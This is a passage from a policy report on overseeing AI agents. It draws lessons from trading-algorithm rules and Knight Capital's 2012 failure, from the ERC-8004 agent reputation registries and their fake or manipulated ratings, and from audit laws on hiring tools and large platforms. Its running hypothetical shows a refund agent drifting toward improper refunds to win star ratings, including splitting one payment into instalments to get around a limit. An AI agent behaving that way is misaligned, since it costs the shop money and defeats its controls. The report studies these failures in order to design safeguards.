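Fixing the measure in advance would suit agents too. A marketplace could require that, at 95% of its shops, agents grant fewer than 4% of out-of-policy refund requests. To avoid the weaknesses in Meta's targets, it should also limit the rate across all requests combined, so that large shops count for more, and cap the rate at any one shop. It would also need a minimum rate for granting valid refunds.

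Reports every four months are too infrequent for an agent that can change after one conversation. A reviewer should get results at least monthly and send its own test requests instead of relying entirely on the company's totals. It should also have the right, as Guidehouse does, to take disputes over information to court, with deadlines, because a company could otherwise delay an audit by withholding records.

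A focus as narrow as the settlement's would work much less well for a general assistant. Meta had to control only one kind of disparity in one kind of ad, and its system still raised a cost that the targets did not measure. A general assistant would need many limits, and improving its score on one could make it worse at something else.

Meta also had a known population to compare against, because each advertiser's targeting defined who was eligible to see the ad. An agent that recommends flats usually has no such population. A tester could instead send it enquiries from pairs of invented renters with the same budget and requirements but names associated with different races, then check whether it offered them the same homes. For the refund agent, the shop's written policy could be the standard. Open-ended advice often has neither a population nor a policy, so a regulator would have to decide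 what a good answer looks like before it could set a numerical limit.

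## Trading venues and the algorithms they host

Meta owned the software that its settlement restricted. A marketplace that hosts agents has a harder task because other firms own the agents. Stock exchanges have dealt with this problem longer than any other regulated platform. They host trading algorithms, which are programs that automatically determine when to buy or sell, at what price or in what quantity. EU law divides the duties between the firm that runs an algorithm and the exchange that hosts it, while a US rule covers the brokers through which algorithms reach the market.

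### Knight Capital's faulty update

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order penalising the firm, traces the causes to 2003.

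Knight's order router received customers' orders and sent them to exchanges in smaller pieces. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

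In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the programme began on 1 August, the seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The old function turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

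Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. No software enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion. Because the account also held shares from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o by restoring the previous version, but doing so made Knight's problem worse because its previous version was the faulty one.

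### A rule that Knight thought it was following

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must also keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. In the first case under the rule, Knight paid $12 million (SEC, 2013), which was less than 3% of what it had already lost. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant, and it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

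Knight had reviewed its own controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, but it fixed only that problem. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, but did not state that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error.

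This failure shows that a firm can have a strong financial reason to be careful, a legal duty to review itself and a senior person who signs the result, and still not have a second technician check an update. One failure isn't enough to judge how often such reviews prevent accidents elsewhere.

### What EU law requires of firms and venues

The EU's main law on trading is *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II. Two European Commission regulations contain most of the detailed rules on algorithms. The Commission's delegated regulation of 19 July 2016, known as RTS 6, covers trading firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, covers trading venues, which include exchanges and similar markets.

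The last column of the table suggests how the same split could apply to the kitchen shop, its refund agent and the marketplace.

| Task | Trading firm | Trading venue | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before deployment and after substantial updates | Requires tests of basic functions and provides the facilities | Shop reruns its saved requests; marketplace supplies invented customers |
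| Limits | Blocks orders outside set prices and sizes; limits its messages | Blocks such orders too; caps each member's orders per second | Shop blocks late refunds; marketplace caps refunds per hour |
| Monitoring | Watches its algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Watches each member's orders and the total, with the same deadline | Shop tracks improper refunds; marketplace looks for sudden rises across shops |
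| Stopping | Can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once | Can cancel a member's orders, suspend the member or halt trading | Either can suspend the agent |
| Identification | Can trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | Can identify the algorithm from a label on the order | Shop labels each action with the agent and version; marketplace stores the label |
| Yearly review | Assesses itself; internal auditors, if it has any, check the report | Assesses itself and, according to risk, its members | Shop reviews its agent; marketplace checks the riskiest shops |

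Firms must also record when each material change to their trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. A designated person must approve each new algorithm or substantial update.

Algorithm labels would have helped Knight's staff find the source of the unwanted shares. An agent's label should also include its version, because a label that named only the router would not have revealed that the eighth server was running old code. MiFID II requires venues to be able to tell algorithms apart, but the article on labels does not specify whether a retrained algorithm needs a new label.

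The EU has amended these rules since 2017 without changing the basic division of duties. In 2022 it tied venues' technical resilience to its general rules on digital resilience in finance. *Directive (EU) 2024/790* (2024) requires venues to publish the circumstances that led to a trading halt and lets regulators step in if a venue fails to halt a disorderly market. Member states had to put it into national law by September 2025. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has proposed rewriting RTS 7, but the 2017 version is still in force. According to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ*, an update to the EU's indicators of market manipulation, made partly to account for algorithmic trading, took effect in August 2026.

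### Controls on the order instead of the algorithm

Testing Knight's new code before release would probably have found nothing wrong, since the code worked on all seven servers that had it. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped much either, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. But RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a firm's software can repeat a trading strategy. When the software reaches the limit, the trading system must shut down until a designated employee restarts it. Such a limit on the trades made for each customer order would probably have stopped Power Peg quickly.

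Controls like this apply to the orders an algorithm sends, so they work even if the algorithm has changed in a way nobody understands. The kitchen shop could add a similar control to its payment software, blocking any refund requested more than 30 days after purchase until staff approved it. Nothing in the agent's notes about generosity or five-star ratings would then affect those refunds. The shop would still need to test the agent's judgement, because the payment software could not check whether a kettle was faulty.

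ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and traders must not be able to change it on their own or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. Instructing an AI agent not to grant late refunds is at best a soft block. The payment software should add up all refunds for the same purchase, in case the agent pays $400 in eight instalments of $50.

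### Responsibility for someone else's program

Members must certify that they have tested each new algorithm to avoid causing disorder and explain how, but RTS 7 does not oblige the venue to check the tests or judge the algorithm's quality. This makes sense because the firm has the code and the venue sees only the orders. It also means the venue relies on the firm's word, which can be sincere and still wrong, as when Knight believed that its controls were adequate.

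A marketplace could easily test an agent's behaviour as well as check its declaration. Some exchanges offer fictitious securities on which members can test their algorithms. Similarly, a marketplace could send each agent invented complaints before admitting it and at random times afterwards. It would need to see only the shop's refund policy, not the agent's instructions or memory.

Under ESMA's briefing, a trading firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier is "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, and its contract should let it inspect test records and suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The AI Act instead places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. Making the user responsible is reasonable for a trading firm with engineers and lawyers, but it would be much less reasonable for a kitchen shop, which cannot inspect the model it rents and has little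 power to negotiate.

Direct electronic access, an arrangement in trading law, is a better model for small deployers. A member of an exchange can let clients trade under the member's trading code, but must ensure that they follow the rules. It has to assess clients before accepting them, give each one a unique identifier, pass all their orders through its own controls and be able to cut them off. A company that supplied refund agents to 1,000 shops could have the same role on a marketplace. It would answer to the marketplace for all of them, and the shops would need only to state their policies and report problems. This would favour large suppliers, since few small ones could afford to monitor 1,000 agents or accept the liability.

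### Fees as a reward

Exchanges use fees and rebates to reward some kinds of trading and discourage others. MiFID II requires these fees and rebates to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory, and they must not create incentives to trade in ways that contribute to disorder or market abuse. Member states can also let exchanges charge more for cancelled orders, or charge higher fees to firms that cancel a large share of their orders.

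The rule for exchanges goes further than the laws that make platforms explain their rankings. A marketplace can comply with those laws by disclosing that star ratings improve a shop's position, even if the ratings encourage agents to overpay customers. Under a rule like the one for exchanges, the marketplace would have to change the incentive, for example by not counting ratings from conversations that ended in a refund outside the shop's policy. Such a rule would be hard to enforce without evidence that the ratings cause overpayment. The marketplace could collect that evidence with a randomised test, as Moltbook could for upvotes.

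### Supervisors' findings and learning algorithms

After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms used pre-trade controls, which automatically check orders before they reach a venue. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were "not always robust". Its summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many firms fell short or by how much. The review also does not establish whether the rules have made crashes rarer.

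In February 2026, ESMA reminded firms that they must check the total of a larger order as well as the small pieces it is split into, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Knight had this problem with Power Peg more than 13 years earlier.

The same briefing covers algorithms that learn. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It says it is good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a data feed or use the algorithm in a new market. It also warns that small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This warning is more explicit than the AI Act, but the briefing is not binding, and the warning does not specify a baseline or how much change should trigger a test.

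ESMA also discusses what counts as one strategy. A firm might treat trading in many securities and venues as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands, and either choice makes its tests hard to compare with other firms'. An agent supplier would face the same question if its 1,000 shops each had an agent with its own memory. ESMA says a strategy must pursue a defined objective, produce observable behaviour, and be testable and distinguishable from others. By that standard, copies of the refund agent that had begun to behave differently would need separate tests.

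In its briefing, ESMA also notes that some firms now use reinforcement learning, deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of these signals when they set their limits. The AI Act adds few requirements because it does not currently treat AI used for algorithmic trading as high-risk.

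### Where agents differ from trading algorithms

Exchanges have three advantages that open agent platforms often lack. Most of their members are licensed firms, so a venue knows whom it is suspending, and a regulator can impose further penalties. Their messages follow a standard format, so software can check an order's price and quantity instantly. Disorder also has measurable signs, such as a sudden price movement, duplicate orders or a surge in messages. On Moltbook, by contrast, outsiders could not tell how many posts were written by people rather than agents.

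A platform can use its terms of access to make members accountable and standardise messages. Exchanges already do some of this under RTS 7, which requires each venue to set conditions for using its systems, check applicants against them, reassess members every year according to risk, and decide on penalties that include suspension and expulsion. Meta imposed human verification on Moltbook within days of announcing its purchase of the platform. A marketplace could require every refund message to state the purchase date, the amount, the reason and the part of the shop's policy that allows the refund.

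Terms of access are still weaker than a licence, because a shop that loses its account on one marketplace can join another, whereas a trading firm that loses its licence cannot simply move to a different exchange. Platforms could also use their terms against competitors. MiFID II counters this by requiring trading venues' access rules to be transparent, non-discriminatory and based on objective criteria. Any law that made marketplaces vet agents should include the same protection.

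No contract can define disorder for every kind of agent. A marketplace can count the refunds that break a shop's policy. A social network can limit spam and impersonation, but it has no comparable policy for deciding whether an agent's opinions have drifted too far.

Even where disorder is easy to define, exchange rules mostly deal with sudden failures. A five-second alert would have helped Knight, but it would probably miss a slow rise in improper refunds. A marketplace would therefore need drift audits as well.

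The emergency stop also needs adapting, because a firm can cancel only the orders that haven't been executed. Knight still owned billions of dollars of shares after it stopped trading for this reason. Venues can reverse trades in exceptional cases, but a marketplace would struggle to recover thousands of refunds from customers who had done nothing wrong. It could instead hold unusually large refunds for a day, which would leave time to suspend the agent and have the shop's staff review the pending payments.

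## Reputation systems for agents: ERC-8004 and the problem of cheap identities

Many markets for AI agents let anyone in, and customers have little to go on except an agent's past record. ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, gives those records a common public format. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft in August of that year, and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. So far, its ratings are little help in judging which agents deserve trust, mainly because a new identity costs almost nothing.

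### Three registries

| Registry | What it records | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner, and a link to a file describing the agent | Anyone can register an agent; the owner can edit the entry or sell it |
| Reputation | Numerical ratings, with optional labels and a link to a longer review | Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators |
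| Validation | Results of checks on particular pieces of work, from 0 to 100 | The owner or an operator requests a check; only the validator named in the request can answer |

"Anyone" here means any wallet, an account that its holder controls with a secret key. Creating a wallet is free, and one person can have thousands.

The Validation Registry could provide the strongest evidence, because a validator might rerun the agent's work and lose a deposit for a false report. But Singh (2026) explains in *What is ERC-8004?* that the developers withdrew this registry for rework, and in September it was not part of the official deployment, so users have only identities and ratings.

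The first draft of ERC-8004 let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted their task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule but warned that it would only partly prevent spam, since an agent's owner could authorise fake clients. The deployed version dropped the rule, so an agent can no longer block critics by refusing to authorise them, but people who have never used the agent can now rate it.

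An ERC-8004 rating proves that a particular wallet posted a particular number at a particular time. It does not prove that the rater used the agent, that two wallets belong to different people, or that the agent had its present owner and model when it earned the rating. ERC-8004 supplies what *Tempting the Agent* calls an agent's protocol identity, but not its economic identity, meaning the accountable person or firm behind it.

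### One rating, from transaction to display

On 30 January, someone gave agent 14645 a rating of 80. The comment in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) praises the way "they've standardized agent interactions" but mentions no task.

To post the rating, the rater's wallet sent a transaction to the Reputation Registry with the agent's number, the value and the comment. The registry's software checks that the sender is not the agent's owner or operator, then publishes the rating with the sender's address. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that the address comes from the transaction, so nobody can post in another wallet's name without that wallet's key. The rater can later revoke the rating, which marks it as withdrawn but does not delete it.

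The registry does not calculate an official score. Websites read the ratings and apply their own formulas. On networks without a Validation Registry, QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* is

score = 0.5882F + 0.2353U + 0.1765K

F is the average of the ratings that carry an approved label, such as "quality" or "trust". U is the number of different wallets divided by the number of ratings, as a percentage. K is the percentage of ratings that nobody has revoked.

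The rating of 80 has no label, so it adds nothing to F. If it were the agent's only rating, U and K would both be 100 and the site would display a score of 41, the same as for a rating of 0 or 100. With the label "quality", the same rating would produce 88. QuickNode marks scores based on fewer than five interactions as low-confidence and tells readers to ignore them.

U can expose a single wallet that posts hundreds of ratings, but an attacker can raise it by using many wallets. Fifty ratings from 50 new wallets give a perfect U and a "high" confidence mark. At the median fees reported in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), those ratings would cost $2.75 on Ethereum or 14 cents on the Base blockchain, plus the cost of funding the wallets. The formula also discounts near-identical ratings and ignores an agent's ratings under any label where that agent accounts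 for more than 30% of the total. An attacker could get past both filters by varying the numbers and choosing a popular label. QuickNode says on its registry page that its explorer penalises ratings from wallets with little history, but the published formula does not include this penalty.

Different sites can give very different impressions of the same agent. RNWY's *Agent8* shows an agent with an average rating of 99 out of 100 from about 1,200 ratings, 1,182 of which came from one wallet. RNWY flags the ratings as coordinated and excludes them from its own score. It gives the agent 61 out of 95 based on its age and ownership history, neither of which shows how good the agent's work is.

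### Use and abuse since launch

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
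| Wallets that posted them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rating wallets flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags come from tracing which account first sent money to each rating wallet. Wallets with a common source may belong to one person, but a company could also have funded wallets for many genuine customers, so Xiong and colleagues describe the groups as candidates. Coordination is more likely because the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels. The lack of payment evidence doesn't depend on the flags. On Base, only 6.2% of rating wallets had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

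Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB. Some of the flagged ratings may have come from automated scoring services rather than from owners promoting their own agents.

A plain average is also easy to manipulate because the registry accepts enormous numbers. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker posts one rating of

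v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. A website could block this attack by ignoring values outside 0 to 100, but one extra rating of 100 would still raise the median agent's average to 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average. This would help agents with many ratings more than typical agents, which have so few that an attacker can easily outnumber the existing ratings.

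The standard's developers warned against using unfiltered averages and left the filtering to others, so these attacks don't contradict anything they promised. The sums at risk were also small. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, although that is 259 times the median cost of the attack. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

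Later counts are much higher but hard to reconcile. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registrations by October, while ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a little-known tracker, showed 2.36 million in early December. ASPERN also found that ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings and that 92% of rated agents had only one rater. If those figures are right, the growth in registrations has not fixed the problem.

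### The price of a new name

Economists studied this problem long before it arose for AI agents. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick modelled a community whose members can cheat and then return under a new name. The others cannot trust newcomers, because any newcomer might be a returning cheat. The paper showed that the community can sustain cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means treating them worse until they have built a record. No other arrangement does substantially better when members can easily change names. Honest newcomers are treated worse even if nobody ever cheats.

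Agent markets already put new agents at a disadvantage. QuickNode gives them a score of zero. *Agent Trust Score*, from the small agent marketplace AbbaBaba, limits new agents to jobs worth $10 and raises the limit as their scores improve.

The strength of the deterrent depends on how much a cheat loses by starting again:

L = c + r(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

Here c is the cost of a new identity, r is the extra income a good name earns per period, and k is the number of periods before the new identity regains that standing. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of income next period. If r is 5 and δ is 0.9, losing a good name permanently costs 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 45. If the agent can instead take a new identity, with c at 10 and k at 2, the loss falls to 10 + 5 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 18.55. The agent then profits from cheating whenever the gain exceeds 18.55.

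A market could make new identities free and require longer dues. Five periods without the extra income would cost a cheat 18.43, which is almost the same deterrent. But honest newcomers would also have to wait five periods, because they can't be distinguished from cheats. Names that can never be replaced avoid this trade-off, since a cheat would risk losing 45 and newcomers would owe no dues.

*Tempting the Agent* adds that a better reputation can make cheating more attractive, because customers trust a reputable agent with more money. In a hypothetical example, an agent keeps 5% of the money it handles as a fee but could steal 25%, so cheating gains it an extra 20%. If it handles 50 per period, cheating gains 10 but costs 10 + 2.5 × 1.71, or about 14.3. If it handles 100, cheating gains 20 and costs 18.55, so it becomes profitable. With a permanent identity, cheating would cost the agent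 45% of the money it handles per period, which exceeds the 20% gain however large the business becomes.

A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct also increases what it loses by cheating, but honest operators have to tie up money. At a discount factor of 0.9, locking up 30 for one period costs 3 (30 − 0.9 × 30), more than half of the 5 that a good name earns. Someone must also decide whether an agent has cheated, which is fairly easy if it disappears with a customer's money but much harder if its advice gets slightly worse.

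### Limiting what fake identities can take

A market can limit the damage fake raters cause without identifying them. In AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to agents it knows. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused trust to cover the whole amount. The payment reserves that trust until a neutral or good rating releases it or a bad one uses it up.

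Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a group of cheats. The group can have at most 20 units of honest buyers' money at risk at a time, whether it has four identities or 10,000. The cheats can't raise this limit by praising or trusting one another. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the limit held. Approving a typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21.

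The limit on losses depends on how well honest agents judge whom to trust. The system also starts from a set of trusted agents, and a new provider pays one of them a fee to join, so newcomers still pay dues. The tests used a network built from past Ethereum transactions and artificial payments, so they are better evidence for the limit than for whether real buyers would find enough trusted sellers.

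Proof of payment is a simpler defence. ERC-8004 already lets a rater attach it, and Xiong and colleagues would require evidence of a payment or a completed task. This would stop people from rating agents they had never paid. An owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet and post a positive review, since the money comes back to them. On a marketplace that takes 10% commission, each fake review of a $20 job would cost the owner $2, hundreds of times the current fee on Base.

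Even a perfect record of payments would not expose the kitchen shop's refund agent, whose high ratings come from real customers.

### Signed descriptions and credentials

Other systems try to establish who published an agent before assessing how it behaved. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent has a "card" that lists its skills and address, and the publisher can sign the card cryptographically. The *ARD Specification*, which describes a protocol that helps software find agents and tools, also covers how to link an entry to its publisher. A signature doesn't show that the description is true, and the publisher can sign a new description after every update.

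*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) adds outside checks of the code, websites and wallets of agents registered under ERC-8004. These are mostly security checks, so an agent could pass them all and still grant improper refunds.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, a public record of conduct, from trust, a private decision by whoever is delegating a task. The same record might justify hiring an agent to draft an email but not to make a payment, because the payment may be irreversible. The paper proposes signed credentials in which the issuer vouches for an agent in a particular context. For the refund agent, an auditor could sign a statement that a named version had granted fewer than 4% of out-of-policy requests in a test of 1,000.

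The next shop would learn much more from this than from a five-star average. But the problem of cheap identities would return in another form, because a dishonest supplier could invent an auditor. Shops would need a list of trusted auditors, and whoever kept it would have considerable power over the market.

### One score for several versions

Singh warns that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so earlier ratings may no longer describe the agent accurately. An ERC-8004 rating has no dedicated field for the version of the agent being rated, although a rater could mention it in a label or the attached review.

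The score can also pass to someone who didn't earn it, because each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell along with its ratings. RNWY's example had changed hands six times. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes identities that nobody can transfer. This would stop open sales, but an owner could still sell the company or the secret key. An honest business that changed hands would also lose its record.

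Suppose an agent has 200 ratings averaging 90, and then a new model makes it worse, so that it deserves ratings of 60. The table shows its score after 20 more ratings, all of 60.

| Rule | Score shown | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average all ratings | 87 | None at first, but buyers may learn to distrust everyone's scores |
| Discount old ratings, giving each new one a 5% weight | 71 | A long good record soon counts for little |
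| Reset at each update | 60 | Becomes a newcomer after every update |
| Separate score for each version | 60 from 20 ratings, beside 90 from 200 | Frequent updates leave few ratings for each version |

With a plain average, the agent's score would fall to 75 only after 200 ratings of 60. Discounting older ratings makes the score react faster, but it also gives recent fake ratings more influence. If the discounted score had fallen to 60, ten fake ratings of 100 would raise it to 76.

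Resetting the score after every update discourages improvements. If a reset costs two periods of a good name's income, as in the earlier calculation, the operator loses 8.55. An update that would earn an extra 0.9 per period for ever is worth at most 8.1, so the operator would lose money by releasing it, even if it fixed a real fault. Operators would also have a reason to hide updates, and some would not know about an update because the model's provider had made it without notice.

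Separate scores are fairer to both sides if the market records a version identifier with each transaction, but they would still miss changes in an agent's memory. It is probably best to show each version's score separately and give its older ratings less weight. A market should take away an agent's established status only if the agent fails the saved tests after a change.

### Laws on reviews and verification marks

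US law already treats some misleading trust signals as deception. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on consumer reviews bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or have never used the product. The rule covers fake reviews written by AI, and it also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive. Businesses that knew or should have known about the deception face civil penalties, but a site is not liable merely for hosting a fake review.

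The Commission also proposed banning the reuse of one product's reviews for a substantially different product, but left this out of the final rule. It can still use its general powers against deception. In 2023 the supplement maker The Bountiful Company agreed to pay $600,000 after the Commission accused it of merging Amazon listings so that new products displayed the ratings of established ones. An agent that keeps its ratings after its supplier replaces the model raises a similar issue. The Commission would have to show that the change was large enough to mislead buyers, which would require comparing the two versions.

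Since May 2022, traders in the EU that display consumer reviews have had to explain whether and how they check that reviewers bought or used the product. They may not call reviews genuine without taking reasonable steps to check. A website showing ERC-8004 ratings to consumers would probably have to say that nobody had checked most of them. Both the US and EU rules protect consumers, so they may not cover a rating that one company's agent gives another's.

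On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because of its blue checkmark. Anyone could pay for "verified" status, and the Commission found that X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The Commission reads the Act as forbidding platforms to suggest falsely that they have verified their users, although the Act does not require verification. A marketplace that called an agent "verified" because its owner controlled a wallet would invite the same objection.

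### What a standard could require

Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend. Work has begun on one part of this. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, joined a project to show who stands behind each agent. A useful standard for reputation would also need rules for the ratings themselves:

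- Each identity leads to an accountable person or firm, and the record shows every change of owner.
- Each rating refers to a real transaction and to the version that carried it out. Sites show ratings without this evidence separately.
- Each label has one scale. Under ERC-8004, raters have used "review" for scores out of 5 and out of 100.
- Sites limit the influence of each person or firm, not each wallet.
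- Sites publish their formulas and keep dated copies of old ones.
- The record includes evidence from everyone the agent affects. For the refund agent, this means the shop's finding on whether each refund followed its policy.
- Operators can contest a rating or a fraud flag before a person who has the power to correct it.

The first requirement is the most important for making reputation work, and also the most controversial. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes tracing every agent to a responsible human through a public blockchain. A record that named that person could permanently link all their agents and customers. Even without names, ERC-8004 lets competitors see which wallets have rated which agents, and nobody can delete the entries. Someone who hired an agent for medical or legal advice might reasonably prefer not to rate it.

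Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person a single free pseudonym in each community, using a cryptographic signature that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Other members would see a person's lasting record without knowing their legal name. The intermediary would still have to check that nobody applied twice, which would exclude people who cannot prove who they are. Companies are harder to limit to one identity, because their owners can set up new companies.

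Permanent identities can also make mistakes hard to escape. A false fraud flag could end a small developer's business, and a marketplace could use its control over identities to keep competitors out. Small deployers might face the same dues and paperwork as large suppliers but have far less income to cover them. A market could reduce these problems by requiring verified identities only for agents that handle substantial sums, and by letting records of old misconduct expire. In the earlier example, a cheat that could not change names would lose 29.3 from a ten-period ban, about two thirds of what it would lose from a lifetime ban. The shorter ban would also let a wrongly punished developer return to the market.

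## Two audit laws in practice: New York City hiring tools and large EU platforms

An audit should be better evidence than a rating, which anyone can leave without justifying it. Two laws already require yearly audits of algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. Both laws have led to published audits, but companies still have a lot of control over what is audited, who audits it and what happens afterwards.

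### What New York employers must publish

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), slides from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), summarises the duties. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the previous year. The employer must also post the audit results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

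The audit compares groups by race, by sex and by the two combined. For each group the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. In this invented example, an employer screens 950 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
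| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 150 | 51 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

The ratio would be 0.87 if the auditor compared only women with men, and 0.83 if the auditor compared only Black with white applicants. The 0.70 ratio for Black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race. Under a convention known as the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is often a reason to investigate in US discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish the 0.70 ratio and keep using the tool.

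The ratio can also make a tool look fairer than it is. If a tool passes 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.89, although the tool rejects women twice as often. A yearly figure can also hide drift. Suppose men's selection rate stays at 40% all year, while women's is 36% for ten months and then falls to 24% after an update. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the ratio for the year is 0.85, although the ratio since the update is 0.60.

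### A search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The research team confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York.

A missing audit does not prove a breach. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, might be hiding a bad result, or might have posted the report where nobody could find it. The team calls this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so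 the rates could differ for other work, such as warehouse jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. People in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. These accounts are based on memory rather than counts, but they would explain why so few bad results appeared.

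In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

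The city committed to adopting most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. A legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation (August 2026) still cited the Comptroller's review as the notable development in New York. The promised enforcement had apparently not yet produced a prominent case.

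### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit every year.

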